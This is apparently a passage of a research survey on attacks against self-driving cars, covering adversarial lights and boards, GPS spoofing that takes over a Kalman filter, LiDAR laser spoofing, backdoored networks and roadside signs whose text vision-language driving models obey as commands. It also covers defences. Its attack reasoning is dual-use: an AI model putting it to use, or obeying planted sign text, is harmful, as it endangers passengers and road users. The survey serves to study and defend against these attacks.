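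The training data probably explain some of this, since just under a quarter of the training scenes were asymmetric. The design of the networks also contributes, because they predict each line partly from the lines near it. If something obscures the place where one edge turns away, the network relies mostly on the opposite edge and tends to copy its shape.

MapTR was also more confident when it made this mistake. Lou and colleagues measured its uncertainty much as Jiao and colleagues did in their lane-centring defence. It averaged 0.178 when MapTR wrongly drew a symmetrical road and 0.464 when it drew an asymmetric one. A defence that is triggered by a drop in confidence might therefore miss this error.

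The attack obscures the cameras' view with either a dazzling light or a printed board beside the road. Lou and colleagues tried to hide a turn, or to shift the mapped road edge so that the car would turn too early. They gave the false maps to a standard planner and counted two kinds of failure on 100 asymmetric scenes. For comparison, they tried random positions for the light or board and kept the best result.

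| Result on 100 asymmetric scenes | No attack | Light, random position | Light, computed position | Board, random position | Board, computed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner finds no path to at least one goal | 27% | 34% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Planned path crosses a real road edge | 10% | 22% | 27% | 11% | 21% |

The 44% and 27% figures include the rate in normal driving, and the largest rise over that rate was 17 percentage points in both rows. The bottom row matters more for road departure because a car that follows a path across a real edge will leave the road, whereas a car whose planner finds no path will probably miss its turn or stop. Most of the rise that the light caused in that row occurred without careful placement, so dazzling a camera seems dangerous in itself.

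Each of these scenes covers a single moment. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect fades once the car passes the light or board, and a planner that keeps recomputing its path may recover in time.

More advanced mapping networks were also vulnerable, with up to 31% of planned paths crossing a real edge. Adding LiDAR reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. For a network called GeMap, the light raised the share of such paths from 10% to 26% with cameras alone, and from 10% to 18% with cameras and LiDAR.

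Lou and colleagues also attacked VAD, an end-to-end network whose tasks include mapping the road. The attacks raised the average error in its planned path over the next three seconds from 0.77 metres to about 3.7 metres. This error includes distance along the road as well as across it, so the car would not necessarily swerve by 3.7 metres. The error was almost the same for every version of the attack, which suggests that the attacker could disrupt VAD's planning in general but not control it precisely.

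Lou and colleagues ran physical tests at eight forks, splits and merges on closed roads in an industrial park, using a car with six cameras. MapTR missed the turn at one of the eight sites without interference, at all eight with the light and at seven with the board. Early turns were much harder to produce, with three successes for the light and two for the board. In all of these tests, the researchers ran the network on pictures taken from set positions, and the car never steered by a false map.

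At night, the light could still hide a turn, but the board failed because it was barely visible. The same error occurred when a passing vehicle briefly blocked the view of a turn, so manufacturers have a reason to correct the bias even if nobody exploits it.

As a defence, Lou and colleagues gave MapTR further training on the 2,471 asymmetric scenes in its training set. This reduced the share of scenes with an unreachable goal from 44% to 33% against the light, but only from 44% to 41% against the board. The share of paths that crossed a real edge fell from 26% to 21% with the light, but rose from 17% to 18% with the board. (The paper's text puts the best improvement in this measure at 3 percentage points, but its detailed results give 5.) More balanced training is therefore worthwhile but far from sufficient. An ordinary navigation map might be a useful second check, because it shows that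 a turn exists even if it cannot locate the kerb precisely, but Lou and colleagues did not test one.

### Networks that output a path

An end-to-end network may have no separate map or lane lines to corrupt, so the attacker has to change the path the network chooses. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor and colleagues did this by painting black lines on simulated roads. The lines made driving networks leave their course and in some cases follow a path the researchers had chosen.

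In *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Works, but Not Everywhere* (2022), Bahari and colleagues studied networks that predict where vehicles will go next. They bent the roads in existing test scenes within realistic limits, and in more than 60% of the scenes they found a change that made a predicted path leave the road. An attacker is unlikely to rebuild a road, so the finding matters mainly for driving on unusual roads. They found similar road shapes in real places, and reduced the errors by 30% to 40% by training on the altered scenes.

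More recent studies let the network drive during the attack. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated town route of 1,130 metres. Both networks combine cameras with LiDAR, but the researchers corrupted only the camera images. They added blur like the kind sound waves can cause in a camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, or faint digital patterns that create ghost objects.

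Blur in every frame did the most damage. Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre rose from 0.23 to 1.47 metres, and Interfuser's from 0.14 to 5.13 metres. The cars left their lanes and eventually got stuck against obstacles. Their driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by at least 98%.

When every fourth frame was blurred, Transfuser kept closer to the lane centre than it had without an attack, but its driving score fell from 100 to 18 because of collisions or traffic violations. A low driving score is therefore poor evidence that a car would leave the road.

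The exact numbers are also somewhat uncertain because they come from a single route. With no attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after completing only 74% of the route, yet it achieved a perfect score in three of the attack settings. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss as chance, but chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) altered camera images in ways that people would struggle to notice. They ran closed-loop tests on SimLingo, a driving network built on a small vision-language model, over ten simulated routes. Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route and never left the road. When the researchers altered one frame in ten, it completed 17% of the distance on average, and its off-road rate rose to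 40.06%. That rate is presumably a share of the driving, because a share of the ten routes would be a multiple of 10%.

One of the rival attacks in that study reduced route completion to zero by making the car stand still, and the off-road rate was also zero. A stopped car can be dangerous in traffic, but in a different way from a car that drives off the road.

This attack would be hard to carry out on a real car. The attacker must digitally insert altered frames into the camera feed and needs access to part of the network. Each frame took about 6.7 seconds to compute on a powerful graphics card, so an attacker would have to prepare frames in advance. Zeng and colleagues proposed printed versions but did not test any.

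The attack also works better when the attacker has access to the target network. In tests on recorded pictures, it succeeded in 69% to 88% of cases when the researchers computed it for the network they were attacking. The rate fell to 13% when they computed it for SimLingo and used it on Transfuser, and to 47% when they computed it for Transfuser and used it on SimLingo.

### Checking whether the pictures agree

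Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², to catch corrupted pictures. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras, and compares each set of pictures with the one before. These should agree in normal driving, but blur, stripes and ghost objects make them less consistent. The detector works outside the driving network, so a manufacturer could add it without redesigning the rest of the system. Each check takes only 0.16 milliseconds.

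On 4,450 test samples, AD² identified every attack and raised no false alarms. The test was easy, though, because the training and test pictures came from the same simulator and the same three attacks, although the routes differed. Sahu and colleagues also tried a method that learns what normal pictures look like and flags anything unusual. It could distinguish the blur from normal pictures but not the other two attacks, so there is little reason to expect reliable detection of new kinds of attack. They did not test attackers who know about the detector.

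Physical attacks pose a more basic problem for this approach. A patch or sign is a real object that looks much the same to every camera and from one frame to the next, so a detector that looks for disagreement would probably miss it. Even a correct alarm helps only if the car can respond safely, for example by stopping under a simple backup controller, and Sahu and colleagues leave that response to future work.

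### Leading a car to another destination

An attacker may want to divert a car to a different destination while it keeps driving normally. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind called JackZebra. The attacker's vehicle drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. The screen displays precomputed patterns that each make the victim's network steer by a different amount. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim's response, and software switches patterns when the victim strays from the attacker's intended route.

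Unlike someone who puts a printed patch on the road, the attacker can therefore correct mistakes along the way.

Sun and colleagues tested 39 diversions in a simulator, with one to three junctions each. They counted an attack as successful if the victim came within six metres of the attacker's destination. The attack succeeded in 34 of the 39 diversions against SimLingo, and in 34 against TCP, a smaller end-to-end network. Across both networks, it succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Simulator crashes, rather than resistance to the attack, caused some of the failures.

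Passengers might not notice the diversion at first, because the diverted cars ran no red lights and braked hard less often than cars that drove the same routes without interference. However, they missed two of five stop signs because they stopped behind the attacker's vehicle and did not stop again at the sign. Bad weather and glare also interfered with the attack. Sun and colleagues repeated one route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and the victim completed the diversion in all but three, two with heavy rain and one with glare from a low sun.

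Sun and colleagues' physical test was much simpler. They used two small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen, and programmed the victim car to drive straight. Patterns meant to steer it left and right changed its average steering angle to 20.5° left and 13.1° right in one room, and 10.0° right in another. This is reasonable evidence that patterns on a screen can steer a physical vehicle in a chosen direction, but it does not show that they could divert a full-size car through several junctions. The study also did not test whether the patterns could force a car off the road.

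Sun and colleagues tested a defence that smooths any part of the image that has unusually sharp detail. It cut successful diversions from 13 to 9 out of 14. But in the four additional attacks that failed, the vehicle had already completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route, so the defence did little to protect anyone on board.

Comparing the car's position with its planned route looks more promising. The simulated victims had satellite receivers, and their networks kept trying to return to the original route, so the cars had the information needed to raise an alarm as long as their satellite positions were correct. Sun and colleagues recommend checks that use maps and several sensors over a longer period, but they did not build any.

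### Signs as commands

A vision-language model can also treat text in the scene as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DriveLM, a driving method that uses such a model. The model receives pictures from six cameras, answers questions about the scene and then outputs an action, such as braking or turning left. The attacker needs to know the model's task and instructions, but not how it works inside. The researchers used a second language model to suggest wordings, tried them on pictures of signs, and kept those that changed the answer most often.

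The researchers then placed the signs in pictures that they had not used in the search. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the attacker's chosen action 82% of the time, compared with 2% without a sign. InternVL, an open-weight model, named it 51% of the time, compared with 33% without a sign, so the attack added only 18 percentage points.

The sign's wording generally mattered more than its appearance, though the best results needed both. In Burbano and colleagues' examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. Bystanders who do not know the language might therefore not recognise the sign as an attack.

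In a physical test, one small robot car stood in front of another, so the correct decision was to stop. With a printed sign in view, GPT-4o chose to go ahead in 88% to 93% of cases, compared with 4% without one. In one explanation, it mentioned the risk of a collision but then cited the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

The researchers scored the model's answers to photographs from the robot's camera, so these percentages are not collision rates. Their only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of flights with a sign and in none without it.

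CHAI changes a broad decision rather than a steering angle. A car commanded to turn left where there is no road might leave the road, but only if the software that carries out the turn fails to check for one. The tests used still pictures, so they cannot show whether this would happen. Both models are general-purpose ones from 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer models or for those trained to drive.

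Burbano and colleagues discuss defences but did not test any. A car could ignore all text, but then it would miss legitimate instructions, such as a sign held up by a road worker. It could accept instructions only from verified senders, but that is impractical on a public street. They conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation, which is hard. For cases like the blocked robot car, a separate collision check that the language model cannot override would be a simpler safeguard.

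### Backdoors in adaptable networks

Some networks can run just a smaller part of themselves when the car needs a quick answer or has little computing power to spare. VillainNet, a 2025 attack, hides a backdoor in one of these parts. The attacker has to interfere with training, as with the poisoned lane detectors, but the trigger works only while the car is using that part.

The backdoor worked about 99% of the time under those conditions, and a defender had to test 66 parts on average to find it. The tests used traffic signs and small photographs, so they do not show how far a car would deviate, but they suggest that testing an adaptable network at one size is not enough.

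*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no reports of real-world poisoning incidents in the media or in earlier research, and argued that poisoned networks are unlikely to reach production because they perform noticeably worse. That argument is weaker for VillainNet, because a backdoor confined to one part of the network barely changes ordinary performance.

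## False satellite signals and the filter that combines sensors

A Level 4 car that steers by a stored map depends on localisation, so an attacker can push it off course without tampering with the road or the cameras. Localisation relies partly on satellite signals, which a transmitter on the ground can imitate. The car's other sensors usually make the false signal harmless, as designers expected, but researchers have found moments when the software that combines the sensor data accepts the false signal and discards accurate data.

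### Why a receiver accepts a false signal

A satellite receiver calculates its position from how long satellite signals take to reach it. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. With signals from four or more satellites, the receiver can solve for its position and the error in its own clock.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that civilian GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated. A receiver therefore cannot check that a signal came from a satellite. If an attacker transmits imitations that are stronger than the real signals, the receiver locks on to them and computes the position the attacker has chosen. Authentication would prevent forgery, but an attacker could still record and replay real signals.

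*GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes a "carry-off" attack, in which the false signals start out synchronised with the real ones and slowly gain power until the receiver follows them. The paper cites a public catalogue of attack patterns that rates this attack as highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and materials it takes, but potentially severe. Shen and colleagues consider spoofing practical because the parts are cheap and other researchers have fooled the receivers of phones, drones, yachts and Teslas. These judgements can be reconciled, because misleading a phone's navigation by a street or two takes much less precision than shifting a car's position by half a metre while the attacker's vehicle and the target are both in traffic.

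### Why fusion looked like a good defence

*Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the localisation software that Baidu built for Apollo. Satellite positioning works best in the open, and LiDAR matching works best where there are plenty of distinctive surfaces, so each can compensate for the other's weaknesses. The inertial unit receives no outside signal, so a false broadcast cannot affect it, but its small errors add up quickly.

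On 48 kilometres of regular roads, the average error was 5.4 centimetres with all three sources and 7.5 centimetres without satellites. On roads with weak satellite reception, leaving the satellites out made almost no difference. Satellites add only about two centimetres of accuracy in ordinary driving and are mainly useful as a backup where LiDAR fails. On a road repaved after it was mapped, for example, a simpler version of the LiDAR matching was wrong by up to 12 metres, while the finished version stayed within about 32 centimetres.

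Designers built sensor fusion to cope with noise and occasional faults, but an attacker can choose an error that looks like noise. Many researchers had thought that fusion might defeat spoofing in practice, because a false satellite position only partly determines the result. If one of the three sources suddenly reports a different position, the other two should show that it is wrong.

### Why the car moves the opposite way

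The controller steers until the estimated position is at the lane centre. If the estimate is too far left, the real car ends up the same distance to the right of the centre.

The inertial unit measures the swerve correctly, but this does not expose the error, because the controller ordered a movement to the right and the measured motion matches the expected one. The attacker has to keep adjusting the false position. To make the receiver report a position half a metre to the left of the car, the attacker must know where the car is at each moment, including how far it has already strayed.

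### The filter's arithmetic

Most of these systems combine their sensors with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and its variance, a measure of uncertainty whose square root is the typical size of the error. Shen and colleagues surveyed 18 localisation papers from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that 14 used a Kalman filter. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on automated vehicles, still describes these filters as a common choice.

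Apollo's filter tracks 15 quantities, including position, speed, orientation and the errors of the motion sensors. The principle is easier to follow with sideways position alone. Between readings, the filter predicts the car's movement from the inertial unit, and its uncertainty grows. Suppose that the estimate is then x with variance P, and that a sensor reports position z with variance R. The filter computes a gain, K, and updates its estimate:

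K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P

The gain is the fraction of the difference between the filter's prediction and the sensor's measurement that is used to correct the prediction. It is close to zero when the prediction is much less uncertain than the measurement, and close to one when the prediction is much more uncertain.

Before using a reading, the filter checks whether it is an outlier. The usual check is a chi-squared test, which compares the squared disagreement with the amount of disagreement that the two variances would lead one to expect:

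χ² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

The usual limit is 3.841. If the value is higher, the filter discards the reading, or in some designs uses only part of it. When the variances are right, about 5% of genuine readings exceed this limit by chance, so a designer cannot lower the limit very far without discarding more good data.

The table shows how a satellite reading that is false by 0.5 metres affects the filter when the filter's uncertainty is low and when it is high. The reading has a variance of 0.04 m², which corresponds to a typical error of 20 centimetres. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Apollo.

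| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter variance P | 0.0025 m² | 0.04 m² |
| Typical error of the estimate | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| Gain K | 0.059 | 0.5 |
| Test value for a 0.5 m offset | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Result | Rejected | Accepted; estimate moves 25 cm |
| Largest offset that passes the test | 40 cm | 55 cm |
| Largest shift from a single reading | 2.4 cm | 28 cm |

In the last two rows, the unsure filter accepts an offset only about a third larger than the confident filter does, but gives it so much more weight that one false reading can move the estimate nearly twelve times as far. The outlier test therefore limits the damage well only while the filter is confident.

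### How the filter comes to reject the correct sensor

One accepted reading rarely matters by itself, because LiDAR keeps correcting the estimate. If the estimate is wrong by e and the next satellite reading is false by δ, the error becomes

e + K(δ − e)

A correct LiDAR reading with gain k then reduces the error to (1 − k) times its previous size. In the Apollo data that Shen and colleagues used, five LiDAR readings arrived for every satellite reading.

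Suppose the filter with the uncertain estimate has just accepted the false reading, so its estimate is wrong by 25 centimetres and its variance has fallen to 0.02 m². If the LiDAR readings have a variance of 0.0025 m², five of them cut the error to less than a centimetre. If their variance is 0.04 m², an error of about seven centimetres remains when the next false reading arrives. These figures ignore the uncertainty that the car's movement adds between readings. A real filter also estimates speed and heading, which a false position can distort, so the position estimate may keep drifting until the next correction.

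The danger comes when the error grows large enough that the outlier test rejects correct LiDAR readings. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 60 centimetres, with a filter variance of 0.02 m² and a LiDAR variance of 0.04 m². A correct LiDAR reading then differs from the estimate by 60 centimetres, which gives a test value of 0.6² / (0.02 + 0.04), or 6, and the filter rejects it. This happens because the test measures only how far a reading is from the current estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

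After that, the car still has three sources of position data, but the attacker controls the only one that still corrects the filter's position estimate. The filter accepts the false satellite readings because they agree fairly well with its estimate, and they can lead it further and further away. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), another survey, likewise states that satellite spoofing can lead to off-road driving when the satellite input dominates the fusion.

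### How often Apollo's filter is vulnerable

Shen and colleagues tested how far spoofing could move the position estimate from Apollo's filter, using a recording of about four minutes that Baidu had made in Sunnyvale, California. They divided the recording into ten-second windows. For each false satellite reading in a window, they tried offsets to both sides and kept the one that moved the estimate furthest.

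In 76% of the windows, even the best attack found moved the filter's position estimate by less than 0.895 metres, the smallest deviation that would take the car off a local road. The first false reading never moved the estimate by more than about six centimetres, and LiDAR soon corrected the error.

In 14% of the windows, however, the attack moved the estimate by more than two metres, enough to take a vehicle off a highway with a narrow shoulder. The error grew exponentially in all of these windows, and the logs showed that the filter rejected the LiDAR readings towards the end. When the researchers removed LiDAR from a separate simulated drive, the error grew in the same way.

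These percentages come from one short drive, so they are a poor guide to how often a fleet would be vulnerable. The search also chose the best offset one reading at a time. A sequence of offsets that gave up some distance early might have achieved more later, so the results are not a strict upper limit.

The attack depended on sensor noise. When the researchers generated an artificial drive on a straight road at a constant 45 mph, with perfect sensor readings, the best attack moved the position estimate by only 7.6 centimetres. In the real recording, the odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's uncertainty was already high at the start, and about 12 times as high when the LiDAR matching reported high uncertainty. The motion-sensor readings had no statistically significant effect, though later work disputes this.

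Better sensors would therefore make the attack harder, but Apollo's were already expensive. Noise is also the reason for using sensor fusion. The filter has to give more weight to satellite signals when LiDAR is uncertain, or they are useless as a backup.

### FusionRipper

An attacker outside the car cannot read the filter's uncertainty, so Shen and colleagues designed FusionRipper, an attack that infers it from the car's movement. The attacker first applies a modest, steady false offset. When the filter's uncertainty is low, the offset has little effect and the car stays near the lane centre. If the car drifts more than it normally would, the uncertainty is probably high, and the attacker increases the offset to cause a take-over.

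The researchers tested this on six recordings, the one from Sunnyvale and five from a public South Korean collection. They tried to drive the car off the road or move it fully into the oncoming lane. With two minutes for each attempt and the best settings for each recording, at least 97% of off-road attempts and at least 91.3% of wrong-way attempts succeeded on every recording. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. Once a take-over had begun, little could stop it, and the average success rate was still above 91% when the researchers required a deviation of ten metres.

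The attack can have a high success rate even though only 14% of windows are vulnerable, because an attacker with two minutes can wait for a weak moment, while a given ten-second window may not contain one. On the Sunnyvale recording, the steady offset alone succeeded in 14.1% of off-road attempts and the growing offset alone in 10.1%, compared with 98% for the two together. Random offsets succeeded in 3.7%. The attack is therefore effective mainly because of its timing, and a car whose filter rarely had high uncertainty would be much harder to attack.

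The 97% figure also assumes that the attacker uses the best settings, which were different for all six recordings and which a real attacker would not know in advance. Shen and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who first practises on other vehicles of the same model, which they estimated would take half a day at most. They chose settings using four of the Korean recordings, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for every combination. The average success rates were 84.2% for off-road attacks and 80.7% for wrong-way attacks. These figures are more realistic for an attacker who can get access to such vehicles, but all five recordings came from the same car, and the chosen settings might work less well in a different city or season.

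### What was recorded and what was simulated

In all of these tests, Shen and colleagues inserted the false positions into recorded sensor data rather than sending false radio signals to a car, because spoofing is costly and legally restricted.

The LiDAR data were also partly artificial. The Korean collection did not include the detailed map that Apollo's LiDAR matching requires, so the researchers supplied the true position at every step, with a fixed and ordinary level of uncertainty. They argue, reasonably, that a perfect LiDAR makes the attack harder. But the attack still worked on five recordings in which the LiDAR position was always correct and its uncertainty was never unusually high, so uncertain LiDAR readings may help a take-over but cannot be necessary for one. Noise in the other sensors may be enough, or the car's motion may matter more than the first analysis suggested.

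A recorded car also can't steer in response to the attack. For the main results, the researchers counted an attack as successful when the position estimate had moved far enough, and assumed that a real car would move equally far the other way. They checked this assumption in two closed-loop tests. In the first, they ran Apollo's control software on the Sunnyvale recording and calculated how its steering would change the later sensor readings. The success rates were 97.0% and 93.9%, slightly below the 98.0% and 97.0% without steering. In the second, they ran the whole Apollo system in a driving simulator. The car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. Two scenarios are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate, but in both, the rest of Apollo's software did not prevent the crash.

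The attack is harder to carry out than one might expect from its success rates. The attacker has to follow the victim, usually for half a minute or more, and continuously measure its position to within centimetres. The attacker's vehicle would need sensors about as good as the victim's. The attacker must also capture the receiver without causing a jump or an unusual level of reported uncertainty.

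Shen and colleagues tested how much precision matters by adding errors to the false positions. With a typical error of 5.8 centimetres, which they calculated from the accuracy of the equipment, the success rate fell by less than one percentage point. With three times that error, it fell to 84.3% for off-road attacks and 74.2% for wrong-way attacks. However, they took the victim receiver's share of the error, one centimetre, from the manufacturer's specifications, which describe reception of real satellites. The largest uncertainty about the attack is probably whether an attacker could control a high-precision receiver in a moving car with nearly the same accuracy, and recorded data cannot resolve it.

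It is also unclear how many other cars are vulnerable. The researchers' attack succeeded every time against two other openly available filters, but those filters were made for general robotics and had errors of more than a metre even without an attack. Random offsets defeated them in over 95% of off-road attempts. These results are therefore weak evidence about commercial cars, whose makers keep their filters private. According to Synced (2021), the researchers warned 29 companies developing or testing automated vehicles. Seventeen began to investigate, and one had started work on a fix.

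### Tests on more recent systems

In the most direct follow-up, *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attacked Apollo's filter again, along with an open-source filter called Shenlan. They report that Apollo has used its filter from version 2.0 through 10.0, so the original finding concerns software that has been in use for years.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with the earlier study mainly about motion. Shen and colleagues had found that the motion sensors played no significant role, but Zhang's team saw take-overs in 16.7% of their trials in turns where the car was also changing speed. They then built their own filter and fed it noise-free data, so that differences in sensor noise could not explain the results. The gain for satellite positions rose as the car accelerated, so the filter gave them more weight. The same false offset also had more effect when the car cruised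 faster. On real Apollo recordings at speeds from 0.5 to 4.5 metres per second, the deviation again grew with speed, and their own filter predicted its size to within 1.3% on average.

Motion may therefore explain some of the take-overs in the Korean recordings, where the LiDAR was perfect but the car was turning and changing speed in real traffic. It would also explain why the earlier artificial drive, at constant speed on a straight road, seemed so safe. Neither study tested this directly.

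Zhang and colleagues also compared FusionRipper with an attack they timed by the car's motion. They added large errors to both attacks to imitate the difficulty of real spoofing. FusionRipper succeeded in about half of its attempts, much less often than in the original study.

| Test on Apollo's filter | Car's reaction | Off-road success | Wrong-way success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, six recordings, best settings for each | Assumed | at least 97% | at least 91.3% |
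| Shen and colleagues, five recordings, settings found on the others | Assumed | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Shen and colleagues, one recording with steering | Calculated | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, FusionRipper with large errors | Assumed | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, motion-timed attack with large errors | Assumed | 82.0% | 73.5% |

The 59.5% success rate is also well below the 84.3% that Shen and colleagues obtained when they tripled their errors. Part of the gap may be due to the attacker's reaction time, which only the later study included in its errors. The success rate evidently depends a good deal on how precise the attacker is assumed to be, and 97% is too high an estimate for an attack on the road.

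Zhang and colleagues went further than the original study by using a real vehicle. It ran an educational version of Apollo 6.0 on a closed road at 1 to 4 metres per second (about 4 to 14 km/h), and it hit the kerb both on a straight section and in a turn. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) also made a full-size test vehicle leave its lane when they ran the attack without LD³, their lane-detection defence. These tests are strong evidence that the effect is not confined to recordings. But Zhang and colleagues again inserted the false positions in software, for legal reasons, and their vehicle had a top speed of 4.5 metres per second.

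Work from 2026 has concentrated on detecting false positions. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) addresses spoofing that looks plausible at each moment and conflicts with the car's measured motion only over time. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) created its test attacks by changing the satellite coordinates in recorded drives. In experiments reported in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) evaded a check that compares satellite positions with motion sensor readings.

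Researchers have confirmed the take-over effect on the filter that Apollo still used in version 10.0, and on a real vehicle at low speed. Others have taken control of car receivers by radio. These studies have not tested the complete attack, in which a transmitter in one moving vehicle controls the high-precision receiver of another precisely enough to take over its filter and steer it off the road. They also do not show whether the private filters of companies such as Waymo have the same weakness.

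## Laser spoofing of position, and checks that catch a false position

A false satellite signal can control the position a car computes only if the fusion software stops accepting correct LiDAR readings. An attacker can also aim a laser at the LiDAR, and researchers have shifted the position computed from it by several metres this way. A car therefore needs a check that catches a false position whichever sensor it came from. The most promising check so far uses cameras to measure where the car is in its lane.

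### How a car fits its surroundings to a map

Each LiDAR scan is a set of points on the surfaces around the car. In scan matching, the software estimates the car's position, usually from the previous scan, and uses that estimate to lay the new points over a stored map. It then shifts and rotates the points until they lie as close as possible to the mapped surfaces. The best fit gives the car's new position and heading.

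The arithmetic is easiest to follow for sideways position alone. Suppose that point i, matched by itself, would put the car at xᵢ, and that it has weight wᵢ. The software looks for the x that minimises

Σ wᵢ(x − xᵢ)²

which is the weighted average of all the xᵢ. If the real points put the car at zero, and false points with a fraction p of the total weight put it at s, the result is

x = p × s

False points with a fifth of the weight, displaced by half a metre, would therefore move the estimate by 10 centimetres.

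Real software ignores points that are too far from any mapped surface, which blocks crude attacks. However, *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving* (Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors can build up because each search starts from the previous result. The error can also persist after the attack ends, since the software keeps searching around the wrong place.

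The fit also depends on the surroundings. A long wall beside the road fixes the car's sideways position but gives little information about how far along the road it is. A built-up street usually has enough real surfaces in other directions to keep the fit from shifting, but in open country the fit may depend on a few objects.

### Errors of several metres on a small robot

A LiDAR can register an attacker's laser pulse as a reflection of one of its own pulses, so an attacker can inject false points or remove real ones by masking them with noise. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods outdoors on a small ground robot, with the laser up to 50 metres away. The paper does not give the robot's speed. The table shows the average error (root mean square) for three common matching programs.

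| Matching program | Real points removed | False points injected |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The study's main claim of errors above 4.2 metres for all three programs therefore holds only for removing points. Injecting points had worked better in simulation, but outdoors the equipment could inject them into only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers.

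Nagata and colleagues measured the distance from the estimated path under attack to the nearest point on the normal path. This mostly leaves out errors along the path, so the figures are probably a fair measure of sideways error. But they cover only the estimated position, and the study does not report a test in which the robot steered by the false position.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The robot located itself by LiDAR alone, whereas most driverless cars combine several sensors. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* expects this kind of attack to make a car drift if LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion. The researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which left fewer distant surfaces to match. They also assumed that the attacker knows the vehicle's fixed route in advance, as with a driverless bus. In simulation, lasers in places the researchers had selected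 caused average errors of 11 to 14 metres, compared with 0.7 to 1.1 metres for lasers in random places.

### When the car steers by the false position

Tanaka and colleagues let a simulated car running Autoware, an open-source driverless system, steer by a false position. They displaced part of the surroundings in its LiDAR scan, and the position error reached 23 metres. Combining the LiDAR with speed and inertial measurements reduced the error, but it could still exceed seven metres. The car left its lane, missed traffic signals and drove onto the pavement. Autoware rejects a position if the scan fits the map too poorly, but this check did not prevent the failures at its default setting.

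Most of the error with sensor fusion was forwards or backwards. That is harmless to lane position on a straight road, but not in a bend. If the car's estimate is a distance s too far ahead, it starts to turn too early, and after turning through an angle θ it is off to the side by

s × sin(θ)

With a position error of seven metres, a bend of only 10 degrees puts the car 1.2 metres off course, well over the lane line on a highway.

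These results are good evidence that a driverless system can follow a false LiDAR position out of its lane, but weaker evidence that an attacker could cause this on a street. In the simulated city, the researchers had to displace a surface the size of a large building front, and they did not use a real laser.

### Attacks in built-up surroundings

Most successful attacks of this kind had required open surroundings. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove this requirement by changing the shape of the false points and moving them over time, so that the matching errors accumulate in one direction.

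The simulations tested attacks from 100 places along each of three recorded routes. An attack counted as successful if the position error reached at least three metres. On average, a fixed false wall succeeded in 22.8% of trials and the new attack in 87.2%. Two of the three matching programs also used an inertial unit, so adding one to the LiDAR is not a sufficient defence by itself.

The physical test took place indoors, with a LiDAR and an inertial unit on a small rig. The success rate was close to 100% for all three programs, but the researchers got this figure by running each program 100 times on recorded data with different random starting values, which is much weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks. They did not use the results to steer a vehicle, and the paper does not give the rig's speed. The study shows that a building-lined street is not a reliable defence, but not how far a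 car travelling at normal speed would deviate.

An attacker may not need a laser. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes an attack that disturbs scan matching by hiding important parts of the physical surroundings. Its tests used recorded LiDAR data.

### Checking position against the car's own motion

Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a signature, which makes false reflections easier to reject. Nagata and colleagues expect this to limit their attack, but older sensors would need replacing. They therefore also propose a software defence, ISD-SLAM. It compares the car's movement as estimated from LiDAR with dead reckoning, which estimates movement from inertial sensors and wheel rotation, neither of which a laser can affect.

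ISD-SLAM computes a weighted sum of the disagreements in direction and speed. When the sum exceeds a threshold, the car ignores the LiDAR position and continues by dead reckoning. After the attack, the software restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one.

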